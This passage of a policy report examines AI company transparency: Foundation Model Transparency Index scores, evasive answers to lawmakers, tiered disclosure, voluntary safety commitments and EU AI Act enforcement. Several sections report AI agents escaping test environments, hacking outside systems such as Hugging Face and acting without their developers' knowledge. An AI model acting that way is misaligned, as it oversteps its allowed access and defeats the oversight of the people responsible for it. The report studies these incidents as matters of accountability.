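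| Thresholds | What result would have stopped this release? | Whether the company set the threshold before seeing the results |
| Authority | Who can stop a release? | Who can overrule that person, and whether it has happened |

A company may have good reasons to withhold some of these answers, but it cannot say the science is too limited to provide them. For example, Senator Hawley asked who let OpenAI's tests continue, and the answer is a name or a job title.

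## What do companies keep secret about their models, and what does that hide?

Researchers at Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT publish the Foundation Model Transparency Index, a detailed public record of what AI companies disclose. A foundation model is a large general-purpose model that people can build other products on, and every frontier model is one. The Index has had three editions, in October 2023, May 2024 and December 2025. The third seems to be the latest, since in mid-October Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) still described the Index as being in its third edition.

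### One hundred indicators

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the latest edition, scores 13 companies on 100 indicators, each covering one kind of information. Of these, 34 concern what goes into a model, such as data and computing power; 30 concern the model and its tests; and 36 concern its use after release. A company gets one point for each indicator it satisfies, with no partial credit.

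Seven companies wrote their own reports. The researchers compiled reports on the other six from public documents, with an AI agent searching for anything they had missed. Two researchers separately scored every indicator. They agreed 89% of the time and settled the rest by discussion. Each company then saw its draft scores and could correct them or disclose more, which raised the average by nearly 10 points.

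The final average was 40.69, often reported as 40, compared with 58 in 2024 and 37 in 2023. IBM scored 95, the highest in the Index's history, while xAI (now SpaceXAI) and the image company Midjourney scored 14. The table shows IBM and seven other developers. A dash means the researchers did not score the company that year.

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | – | 64 | 95 |
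| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 |
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 |
| Mistral | – | 55 | 18 |
| xAI | – | – | 14 |
| Average of all companies scored | 37 | 58 | 40.69 |

The score of Mistral, a French developer, fell by 37 points in a year, Meta's by 29 and OpenAI's by 14. Meta had the highest score of any company in 2023.

### How much of the fall is real?

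The drop from 58 to 40.69 exaggerates the change in what companies disclose, because the researchers rewrote the test. Of the 100 indicators in 2025, 55 were new and 36 were altered versions of old ones, so only nine stayed the same. Many became stricter. For example, a developer could once earn a point by loosely describing what its model can do, but now has to list the abilities it deliberately trained for.

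In 2025 the researchers also scored four companies for the first time, and without them the average would have been about 49. Mistral and Anthropic wrote their own reports in 2024 but not in 2025. Companies that write their own reports score about twice as high as the others, partly because they can include facts that no outsider could find.

Even so, some companies became more secretive. In 2024 OpenAI named the company that supplied its computing power, and Meta gave the number of chips it had used. Neither did so for its 2025 model. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the share of companies that agreed to submit a report when researchers contacted them also fell, from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025. Microsoft, Nvidia and Apple were among those that declined. One company that declined said its team was too busy, and another said it did not consider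 itself an AI developer.

The rise in 2024 also needs careful interpretation. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) used the same 100 indicators as the first edition, but the researchers asked companies for information instead of only searching for it. The companies published new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each. Some of it was easy to give, such as confirmation that a company did not pay people to create training data. But the researchers had no legal power to compel answers, so a good deal of the earlier secrecy must have been habit. Their requests were also unusually precise. By 2025 they included a definition and an example of an acceptable answer for each indicator, which few letters from lawmakers do.

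A company can get a high total without being open about danger, because a point for carbon emissions counts as much as a point for a risk test. Writer, which makes AI for businesses, scored 72 in 2025, about twice OpenAI's score, but it satisfied two of the five indicators about risk, while OpenAI satisfied three.

### Six things outsiders cannot check

A developer might assure a government that it removed instructions for making nerve agents from its **training data**. Nobody can confirm this without searching the data, but companies satisfied only 15% of the indicators on what their data contains, the lowest share for any topic. Secrecy about data also makes test results harder to trust. A model trained on the test questions may score well by reproducing memorized answers, and one trained on a safety test may look safer than it is. None of the 13 companies adequately disclosed how much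 its training data overlapped with its tests.

Several laws use the computing power that went into a model to decide whether the strictest rules apply. A company can say that its model falls below the threshold, but only IBM and Writer published how much computing power their final training run used. Wan and colleagues note that developers disclose the least about computing power for the models thought to have used the most.

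When a company updates a model, it may argue that the change is small and that the old safety tests still apply. Secrecy about **model design** makes this hard to check, because outsiders need to know which earlier model the new one came from and what changed. Google, OpenAI, Amazon, xAI, Mistral and Midjourney satisfied none of the indicators on basic information about the model. Customers usually cannot examine the model themselves. Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* (2026) reports that companies most often released notable models in 2025 through an API, an online connection that lets people use a model without having a copy of it.

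The Index covers each company's flagship released model, so a company could score 100 and disclose nothing about unreleased models that its staff already use. OpenAI told MPs that it had scrapped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, but that left open whether its own staff would keep using the model. A company's claim that it has its most capable system under control is therefore very hard to check. The count of internal boundary violations that House Democrats requested in August 2026 would have been some evidence for or against that claim.

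Companies are much more willing to publish **test results** that help them sell a model than results about its risks. Twelve of the 13 companies published results on what their models could do, but only AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI published risk evaluations when they released their models. Only IBM included the code and prompts needed to repeat them. Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI were the only companies to publish measurements of how well their safeguards worked. When a company says a model passed its tests for dangerous abilities, a reader usually cannot tell how hard the tests were or how many times the company ran them, even if the system card comes out on time.

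Last, companies withhold most of what they know about **use and harm after release**, so nobody can check a claim that misuse is rare. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures and misuse, recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024, according to Help Net Security. Whether the rate of incidents rose or fell depends on how much people used AI, and no company gave detailed usage figures for its flagship model. If use doubled in 2025, the rate fell by about a fifth, but if use grew by only a tenth, the rate rose by about 40%. OpenAI had previously explained how it warned, suspended and banned people who repeatedly broke its rules, but it published much less about this for its 2025 model. Anthropic did better than most, publishing an analysis of a million consumer conversations.

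### What Amazon and Google would not tell the Australian Senate

In 2024, the Index researchers got new facts out of companies, but an Australian parliamentary committee had much less success. It wanted to know whether Amazon, Google and Meta had trained AI on the personal data of people who used their other products. This matters for safety because a model can sometimes repeat its training data, including private information.

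Matt Levey, who headed Amazon's public policy work in Australia and New Zealand, confirmed that the company used a "limited number of voice recordings" from Alexa, its voice assistant for the home, to improve the service. Senators asked what proportion of recordings this was. He said he would send the figure later but never did, according to the Australian Senate's *Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2024). The committee then sent Amazon written questions about Alexa, and Amazon referred it to the terms of use and privacy policy, which did not answer most of them. The senators also asked whether Amazon trained its model on content from Prime Video, Kindle and Audible. Amazon replied, "we don't disclose specific sources of our training data".

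Google said clearly that it did not train on data from business customers of Cloud and Workspace unless they had agreed. It was vaguer about its other products. When senators asked about Gmail and Google Books, Tulsee Doshi, the company's product director for responsible AI, said that its models trained on "publicly available information from the web". The committee then listed 28 Google products and asked which had supplied user data for training. Google repeated that it used only publicly available data and pointed to its privacy policy.

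Google's reply, read literally, could mean that no private data from any of the 28 products went into its models, which would be a good answer. But some of what people put on Google's services may be both user data and publicly available, so the reply did not establish which products had supplied user data. The reply is also hard to reconcile with the answer about business customers, because data that a customer has agreed to share is not public. Google could have clarified this by writing "yes", "no" or "public posts only" beside each product.

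Meta was more open in one respect, confirming that it had trained on public Facebook and Instagram posts going back to 2007. But it did not answer when the committee asked about private messages on Messenger and WhatsApp, or about photos of children that adults had posted.

All three companies repeatedly cited their privacy policies and terms of use. Those documents are public, but the committee pointed to a study that found an average Australian would need 46 hours a month to read every privacy policy they came across. A policy also describes what a company may do with data, while the senators were asking what it had done.

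The committee complained of the companies' "disappointing avoidance" of its questions and gave this as one of its reasons for recommending that Australia classify all general-purpose models as high-risk. It also recommended a new law for high-risk AI. More than a year later, the Australian Government (2026) replied that existing laws would remain the foundation of its approach, so the committee did not get the law it wanted. The government did rule out a copyright exemption that would have helped developers train on Australian work.

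### The case for secrecy

Doshi told the senators that Google had to balance openness against protecting users' privacy and intellectual property. The committee, which accused Google of taking other people's work, found this hypocritical. But developers have strong reasons to keep much of this information secret.

One reason companies keep their training methods secret is that a good method costs far more to find than to copy. IBM estimated that one of its Granite models cost $10 million, of which only $2 million paid for the final pre-training run, the main stage of training. Another $4 million went to processing data, $2 million to searching for good training settings, and $2 million to later training and experiments. A rival that learned the settings could skip the search. The most advanced models cost far more, so their developers have more to lose. A cautious developer can also argue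 that publishing its methods would make everyone less safe by helping reckless competitors catch up.

Google told the Index researchers that exact computing figures could expose its approach if someone combined them with details of the model's design and training data. It also warned of data poisoning. If attackers know which websites a model learns from, they can plant text there to teach it falsehoods or hidden behaviours.

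Theft is an even bigger danger. A trained model is a set of numbers in a file, and someone who steals the file has the whole product and can try to remove its safeguards. A developer would be foolish to publish in detail how it protects that file.

Publishing a test for dangerous abilities may teach readers something dangerous, and later models may learn the answers from the internet, which would make the test useless. Privacy is another reason for secrecy, since training data often contains personal information and people tell chatbots things they would not want anyone else to read.

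These reasons justify a lot of secrecy, but companies also use them too broadly. Anthropic gave the same one-sentence explanation, about protecting competitive advantages and intellectual property, for 27 of the 100 indicators. Google's reasons were often specific to the indicator, so an outsider could at least argue with them. Eight of the 13 companies, including Anthropic and Google, disclosed enough about their defences against theft to earn a point. Wan and colleagues think a company can disclose this much with little or no loss of security.

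IBM's score of 95 shows that a company can disclose nearly everything on the list and stay in business. It is weaker evidence about what OpenAI or Google could publish without hurting their business. IBM sells to other businesses, which want to know where a model's data came from, and thieves have much less reason to steal a $10 million model than the most capable one in the world.

### Showing different things to different people

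Most of these reasons are objections to public disclosure. A company can instead use tiered disclosure, publishing some facts, giving others to a regulator in confidence, and letting cleared evaluators examine the most dangerous material on the company's premises. These evaluators are outside experts who have passed security checks and agreed to protect what they see.

Anthropic's trial of whether Claude Opus 4 could help someone acquire a biological weapon is an example of a test that needs some secrecy. Anthropic published the main results, but publishing the best plans that participants wrote would have been reckless. The table shows one way to divide access to the records of such a trial.

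| Record | Public | Regulator | Cleared evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average scores, margin of error and threshold | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Number of times the company ran the trial | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Results of every run, including discarded ones | No | Yes | Yes |
| Who approved the release, and who objected | Job title of the approver | Yes | No |
| Tasks and marking scheme | General description | On request | Yes |
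| Plans that participants wrote | No | No | Yes, on the premises |
| The model without its safeguards | No | No | Yes, on the premises |

The regulator sees who objected to the release because it has to judge the company's decisions. Only the evaluator, which has to judge the science, needs to see a plan to acquire a weapon, and it does not need to know who objected.

Suppose the threshold is 70% and the company ran the trial five times, with scores of 58%, 63%, 66%, 71% and 74%. If it published only the 58%, every statement in its system card could still be true. A reader who knew about all five runs would at least ask about the other four. Given all five scores, the regulator would see that two had crossed the threshold and could ask why the company released the model anyway.

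The regulator still might not know whether the trial was any good. The tasks may have been too hard for any help to make a difference, or the participants may have been bad at using the model. An evaluator who can read the tasks and the plans, and try the unprotected model, could find this out and repeat part of the trial.

The same approach works for other secrets. A company could publish a range for the computing power it used and give the regulator the exact figure. It could let evaluators search its training data for test questions or dangerous instructions without letting them copy it. After release, it could publish totals for each type of misuse without revealing anyone's conversations. Amazon could have told the Australian senators in confidence what share of Alexa recordings it used, if it thought the figure would help a competitor.

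The public benefits from the confidential tiers only if the people in them can contradict the company. A company can reasonably forbid an evaluator to reveal the tasks in a weapons trial. But if the agreement also stops the evaluator from saying publicly that the company's summary is misleading, the public still has to take the company's word.

Tiered disclosure also has drawbacks. Each additional person with access could leak the secrets, and a regulator that held every developer's secrets would be an obvious target for spies. A company with customers worldwide would also have to decide which governments to trust, and the others would see only what the public sees. Some governments have not given anyone the regulator's role. Australia's new AI Safety Institute will test frontier models and advise ministers, but the Australian Government has said the institute "will not be a regulator".

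## Have companies kept their voluntary safety promises?

AI companies have made voluntary commitments to governments, promising some openness and caution that no law required. A company that breaks such a commitment faces no legal penalty. The largest developers made three important sets of commitments between 2023 and 2026. They have kept some and been late with others, and many are too vague to tell whether they have been kept.

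### What the companies promised

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, agreed to the eight commitments in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. They promised, among other things, to test their models for dangerous abilities, share information about risks, protect model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, and report publicly on what their models can and cannot do.

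Sixteen organisations signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Each agreed to publish a safety framework with thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable.

The third set came on 29 September 2026, the day before Senator Hawley's hearing. President Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia, along with OpenAI's president, signed a two-page accord. It commits each company to four layers of control: internal safeguards, an internal team that checks them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board. Trump called the accord "morally binding", according to CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls* (2026).

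The table quotes the most important words from the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), the copy of the Seoul text in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), and the accord as quoted in Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary*.

| Year | Operative words | Specific enough to break? |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | "publish reports for all new significant model public releases within scope" | Yes, but there is no deadline |
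| 2023 | "commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams" | No |
| 2024 | Publish a safety framework "by the upcoming AI Summit in France" | Yes, with a date (February 2025) |
| 2024 | "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if risks stay above the thresholds | Partly, because each company sets its own thresholds and judges its own risks |
| 2024 | "Explain how, if at all, external actors" help to assess risks | Yes, but there is no deadline |
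| 2026 | "robust internal controls" | No |
| 2026 | Ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways" | Yes, if read literally |
| 2026 | "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator" | Yes, but the company chooses the auditor |

The promise about hacking is surprisingly strong. It sounds much like the guarantee that House Democrats sought from OpenAI and Anthropic in August but didn't get. The companies would probably say they promised only to build controls with that aim.

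Trump set up the government's voluntary cybersecurity tests as a separate scheme by executive order in June 2026. Companies may give the government access to a model up to 30 days before its public release, according to the law firm King & Spalding. *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026), a summary by the law firm Skadden, treats the scheme as a continuation of the 2023 approach with more emphasis on national security.

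Officials finalised the test protocols in August. PYMNTS, citing Reuters, noted that they did not disclose the methods, the benchmarks or how they would share the results. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the rules were still private after a White House meeting with the largest developers that week. Secrecy protects the tests, but it also means the public can't judge what a pass means.

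### Scoring the 2023 promises

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) splits the eight commitments of 2023 into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company runs a programme to detect insider threats. It scores all 16 signatories on what they had publicly disclosed by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every indicator separately, the same method used in the Foundation Model Transparency Index. In this study, they agreed 76% of the time.

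| Company | Signed | Score |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | July 2023 | 83% |
| Anthropic | July 2023 | 80% |
| Google | July 2023 | 77% |
| Microsoft | July 2023 | 73% |
| Amazon, Meta | July 2023 | 67% |
| IBM | September 2023 | 53% |
| Nvidia, Salesforce | September 2023 | 50% |
| Cohere | September 2023 | 43% |
| Inflection | July 2023 | 37% |
| Adobe, Palantir, Scale AI, Stability AI | September 2023 | 37% |
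| Apple | July 2024 | 13% |

The 16 companies averaged 53%. They did worst on protecting model weights, where they averaged 17% and 11 scored zero. They averaged 34% on rewarding outsiders who report flaws. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government, through agreements that gave the US AI Safety Institute access to their models. Even OpenAI did not earn the point for reporting its model's limitations, which it had explicitly promised to do.

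The highest average score, 92%, was for watermarking and other ways to identify AI-generated images and sound. Half of the companies got these points automatically because they made no models that generate images or sound.

A low score does not prove that a company broke its promises. Only one of the eight commitments was a promise to publish anything, so a company could guard its weights well, say nothing about it and score zero. Some promises also made little sense for companies that mostly do not train models. But each indicator on weight security was met by at least one company, so the others could probably have disclosed more without helping thieves. Most companies in the 2025 Index disclosed something about how they protect their weights, which may reflect an improvement, although the two studies covered different companies and used different criteria.

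The scores can also make companies look better than they should. Wang and colleagues gave credit for any constructive step, even if the company also did things that undermined that step. They also did not try to determine whether the promises changed what companies did.

### Google and the missing safety report

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it called its most capable model yet, on 25 March 2025 without publishing a safety report. On 2 April a spokesperson told *Fortune* that Google had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming" (Nolan and Kahn, 2025, *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*). Google did not say whether the British or American government institutes had tested the model.

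The next day Tulsee Doshi, who led the Gemini product, said the report was missing because the release was "experimental", and that Google would publish a model card when it launched the production version. By then Google had offered the model to all its free users, TIME reported.

Google published a short model card on 16 April, 22 days after the release. On 28 April it added a 17-page document with detailed test results, which showed "significant" but not yet dangerous progress in areas including hacking. The document mentioned "third-party external testers" without naming them. A longer report in June did not name them either, according to *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments* by the campaign group PauseAI.

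On 29 August, 60 British lawmakers accused Google DeepMind of breaking its Seoul commitments. Their open letter, PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025), now lists 63 signatories. They asked the company to treat any publicly accessible model as deployed, to publish a timetable for future safety reports, and to disclose who outside the company tested each model and when.

Google DeepMind replied, "We're fulfilling our public commitments, including the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments". It told TIME that it had shared the model with the UK's AI Security Institute and outside experts, including Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis. But it gave the institute access only after releasing the model.

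Much of the dispute was about the meaning of "deploying". In paragraph I of the Seoul text, companies promised to assess a model's risks "before deploying" it. Google treated the March version as an experiment that came before the real launch, while the lawmakers argued that a model is deployed once anyone on the internet can use it. The Seoul text defines "frontier AI" and "home governments" but not deployment. The lawmakers' reading is more natural, since calling a dangerous model experimental does not make it safer.

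Even if that point is correct, Google may not have broken paragraph I. Google said it had tested the model before March, and companies promised to consider outside evaluations only "as appropriate". Google could also point out that its home government under the Seoul text is the American one, so it had not clearly promised to give a British institute early access.

The lawmakers had a better case under paragraph VIII, in which companies promise to explain how outsiders help to assess risks. Unlike paragraph VII, it has no exception for sensitive commercial information. Journalists asked Google in April whether government institutes had tested the model, and Google did not answer until August. Google can argue that it had no deadline and did eventually explain. But a promise to explain does little good if the company can wait five months, because hundreds of millions of people may have used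 the model by then.

Like Google, OpenAI and xAI had late or missing reports. OpenAI took 22 days to publish one for its Deep Research tool, and xAI had published none for Grok 4 more than a month after its July release. *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (Nolan, 2025) reports that OpenAI decided not to publish one for GPT-4.1 because it was "not a frontier model". The 2023 text gives that argument some support, since it covered only models more powerful than those already available.

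### What the British government did about it

Britain co-hosted the Seoul summit, so MPs asked ministers what they were doing to make signatories honour their commitments. In July 2025, Feryal Clark, a junior technology minister, replied, "We expect all signatories to the Seoul commitments to stand by their agreements." Clark added that the AI Security Institute was discussing safety frameworks with all the major developers, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

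Clark also answered a question about what assessment the government had made of Google's compliance over Gemini 2.5 Pro. Clark gave nearly the same answer as before and welcomed a framework Google had recently published (Parallel Parliament, *Google*, 2025). Clark did not say whether the government had made an assessment, so the reply would count as redirected if a company had given it.

Google later gave the institute access to Gemini 3 before release. In January 2026 an MP asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had done the same with their latest models. The government refused to give a "running commentary", citing commercial and security sensitivities, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Ministers may need to keep such details private so that companies keep cooperating. But the government knows which companies gave early access, and if it won't tell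 Parliament, companies lose little by refusing access.

Four developers agreed in 2023 to let the British institute test models before release, but three had still not done so by April 2024, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*.

### How a company can rewrite its own rules

A company can change its safety framework without any government's approval. The Seoul signatories agreed that their approaches "may evolve" as long as they explained the changes publicly. Read literally, this permission applies to every numbered paragraph of the commitments, including the promise not to deploy a model that is too dangerous.

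The original 2023 version of Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures could not keep up (quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*). Anthropic dropped that commitment in version 3.0, published on 24 February 2026.

Anthropic argued that if a careful developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" (Shapero, 2026, *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*). It had also hoped for an industry consensus on the risks, which never came. Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* quotes a company statement that cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

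Anthropic's new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) added a safety roadmap, regular risk reports and external review. Anthropic thus replaced a promise about what it would do with promises about what it would disclose. The new promises have produced useful information, including the risk ratings that Anthropic raised after the summer's incidents, but a risk report does not stop a company from training a dangerous model.

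The blogger thezvi reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outside observers thought Anthropic had broken its word. Anthropic did withdraw its promise to pause openly instead of ignoring it, and its argument about competitors may well be right. But it had competitors in 2023 too, and a promise to pause matters most when pausing would hurt the company. Governments that relied on the old promise lost its protection whether Anthropic broke it or withdrew it. Anthropic's website lists three further versions of the policy published by the end of May.

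### Is flexibility worth the lack of enforcement?

Companies can make promises much faster than legislatures can pass laws. The accord of September 2026 dealt with models that hack outside systems only two months after OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had escaped during tests. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reports that by the time of the accord, Meta had disclosed an incident of its own and Anthropic's count of incidents had risen to four. Congress had passed nothing comparable. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* reports that the House Speaker, Mike Johnson, said technological progress had "rendered obsolete" the ideas in an earlier House report on AI.

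Voluntary rules also let companies try different methods and focus on safety instead of limiting their legal risk. Some of these experiments outlast the promises. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, company frameworks became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union.

But a company can also use this flexibility to weaken a promise, and it usually decides alone whether a change is an improvement. Krishnan reported that Senator Richard Blumenthal dismissed the accord on these grounds, saying that companies could simply stop being "morally bound". The accord has no enforcement mechanism, no common auditor and no set testing method. Outside auditors report to a committee of the company's own board, so a bad result could stay private.

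Public criticism is the main penalty for breaking a voluntary promise, and it works unevenly. It may have helped to get Google's testers named, but it did not restore Anthropic's promise to pause. It works best when a promise is easy to keep, such as publishing a report, and has little effect when a competitor is ahead. Even Anthropic's witness in London wanted binding rules.

Governments could make the promises more useful without a new law by asking for details that outsiders can check. Wang and colleagues suggest that, six months after making a commitment, companies publish a report on what they did to keep it. For the accord, that report would be due at the end of March 2027. Each company could name its outside auditor and the members of its board committee, give the date of the first audit, and say whether the auditor is free to publish its findings.

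## What must companies disclose by law?

California, New York and the European Union have turned some of the voluntary promises AI companies made in 2023 and 2024 into legal duties. California's law took effect on 1 January 2026, and New York's will follow on 1 January 2027. The EU's rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026, twelve days after OpenAI acknowledged the attack on Hugging Face. Britain has no equivalent law.

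### How a question becomes a fine in Brussels

The EU's AI Act puts its strictest duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning those capable enough to cause large-scale harm. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow* gives the threshold as 10²⁵ (ten trillion trillion) computing operations in training. The European Commission's AI Office supervises these models. Fortune (2026) reported in July that the office was hiring 38 more people.

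An inquiry usually starts with a request for information. *Article 91* of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission demand the documents a developer must keep and any other information it needs to assess whether the developer is complying with the Act. Each request must specify the information wanted, set a deadline, and warn of fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. The developer's lawyers may write the reply, but the developer remains responsible for it.

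If a company's reply is insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model. Under *Article 92*, the Commission can demand access through an API or other technical means, including source code, and can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. The office can also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, for example after a warning from its panel of scientists.

Under *Article 93*, the Commission can then request that a company take measures to reduce a serious risk, or that it restrict, withdraw or recall a model. If the company offers its own commitments to reduce the risk, the Commission can make them legally binding. The company could not then drop a binding commitment by publishing a new version of its policy, which is how Anthropic dropped its promise to pause training.

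Refusal at any of these stages can lead to a fine. *Article 101* sets the maximum at 3% of the company's worldwide turnover in the previous year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission must show that the company acted intentionally or negligently, and must let it respond to preliminary findings. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

The most important part of these articles is that the Commission can fine a company for giving incomplete information, whereas a company that answers Congress in generalities takes little legal risk. The power to fine is effective only if officials ask precise questions, because a company can answer a general question in general terms and call the answer complete.

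Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer, told MLex (2026) that the AI Office cannot keep a model off the European market and can do no more than impose fines. Article 93 lets the Commission request a model's withdrawal, but the Act's penalty for refusing is a fine. Scannell is roughly right in practice, since a company willing to pay could leave its model online.

The Commission's power to question staff is also limited. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes interviews and inspections of premises as powers over AI systems, such as a chatbot that a developer builds on its own model. The Act's articles on models mention neither power. The Commission could probably interview people who work on ChatGPT, but it is less clear whether it could interview the engineers who tested an unreleased model.

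### Deadlines in the Code of Practice

The Act itself requires only that developers report serious incidents "without undue delay" (Article 55, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya). Independent experts wrote more detailed rules in the safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025). Signing the Code is voluntary. Companies that sign can use it to show that they comply with the Act, and those that don't must show this another way. OpenAI and Anthropic both signed.

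The Code gives signatories between 2 and 15 days to send a first report, depending on how serious the incident is. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) notes that the two-day deadline applies to serious disruption of critical infrastructure. A serious cybersecurity breach has a five-day deadline. After the first report, signatories must send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). The reports must cover the harm, the chain of events and the root cause.

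These deadlines start when the company becomes aware of an incident, so a company that never checks its records could avoid them. The Code partly deals with this by requiring signatories to look for incidents, including in press reports and research papers, and to give users a way to report them.

Signatories also have to send the AI Office a Model Report describing a model's risks and safeguards before they release it. Most of this material goes to the regulator rather than the public. The European Commission has companies file their incident reports, safety frameworks and Model Reports through a secure channel, which weakens the argument that full answers would help competitors or attackers.

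The Commission also says that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. In *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, act legal compares this with the EU's rules on data breaches but doubts whether it will hold in practice. A developer's lawyers would also have reason to doubt it, because the Commission's assurance does not bind an American court hearing a claim for damages.

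### "How many incidents?"

OpenAI and Anthropic told the European Commission about their test escapes before making them public, according to officials quoted in Reuters' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026). The Commission sent its first formal requests for information in late August. They went to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia, according to Borak's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026). Some requests concerned security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. Others went to companies that had not published the required summary of their training data.

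The Commission did not name the recipients at first. In October Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, confirmed that they included OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies, according to dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026).

On 6 November the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about the incidents themselves. Virkkunen told journalists in Lisbon that the Commission wanted to know how many there had been and which had happened in Europe, as ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reported. She said both companies had filed incident reports, but the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing.

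House Democrats, who could not fine anyone, had asked for a similar count in August and received no figure. The companies answered the Commission on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*. The replies are confidential, so the public cannot tell whether either company supplied the number.

On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited unnamed sources as saying that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies that month, though it might wait until January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission had requested information and was assessing the replies. An investigation would not mean that either company had broken the law, but it would cause political friction, since President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies.

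### Does the AI Act cover a test that goes wrong?

OpenAI and Anthropic may have a good defence. Article 2(8) of the Act, which Apollo Research quotes, exempts "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before its release. Some of the models that attacked Hugging Face were unreleased.

There are sound reasons for the exemption. A developer cannot know how dangerous a model is until it has built and tested it. If a failed test could lead to a fine of hundreds of millions of euros, a company might avoid the tests most likely to reveal a dangerous ability. Companies also need to know in advance which rules apply to them. The Commission told MLex that it would decide case by case, and Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, said that this was "not enough for legal certainty".

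The Commission has suggested two reasons the exemption might not apply. It told MLex that using a model inside a company might count as placing it on the market. A Commission official said that the Act does not apply during a test but begins to apply if the model gets out and affects the EU market, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. On the second reasoning, the abandoned German website that OpenAI's agents used gives the Commission a European connection, although it may be hard to show that what happened there had much effect on the market.

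Other parts of the Act support the Commission's position. Article 55 requires developers of the riskiest models to assess risks from "development" as well as use. *Recital 115* (Mishcon de Reya), an explanatory passage of the Act, says that developers should report any serious incident caused by a model's development or use. But a company could reply that these duties cover only models it has released or is about to release, not an experimental model it never sells.

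The exemption also does not cover testing in real-world conditions. This limit may not help the Commission much with the Hugging Face attack, because the Act defines such testing as a trial of a system for its intended purpose, and OpenAI had meant to keep its agents in a closed environment. An evaluation that deliberately gives an agent access to live websites is closer to a real-world test.

Bloomberg's sources said the Commission could also argue that the companies failed to assess the risks of their internal research properly. This may be its best argument because it concerns the companies' own conduct rather than where the model ended up. The companies would still invoke the exemption first, and the EU's courts may have to decide how broadly it applies. Lagodinsky thinks the Act will need updating if they read it broadly.

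### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Most of its duties apply to "large frontier developers", whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million. A company that trains efficiently could build a dangerous model below the computing threshold. From 2027, California's Department of Technology must review these definitions every year.

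California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and update it annually. They must also publish a report with each new or substantially changed frontier model, covering its intended uses, its restrictions and the results of catastrophic risk assessments. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* adds that the framework must describe how the company protects unreleased model weights and responds to incidents. Before SB 53, companies had promised similar documents but could miss their deadlines without penalty, as Google did with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

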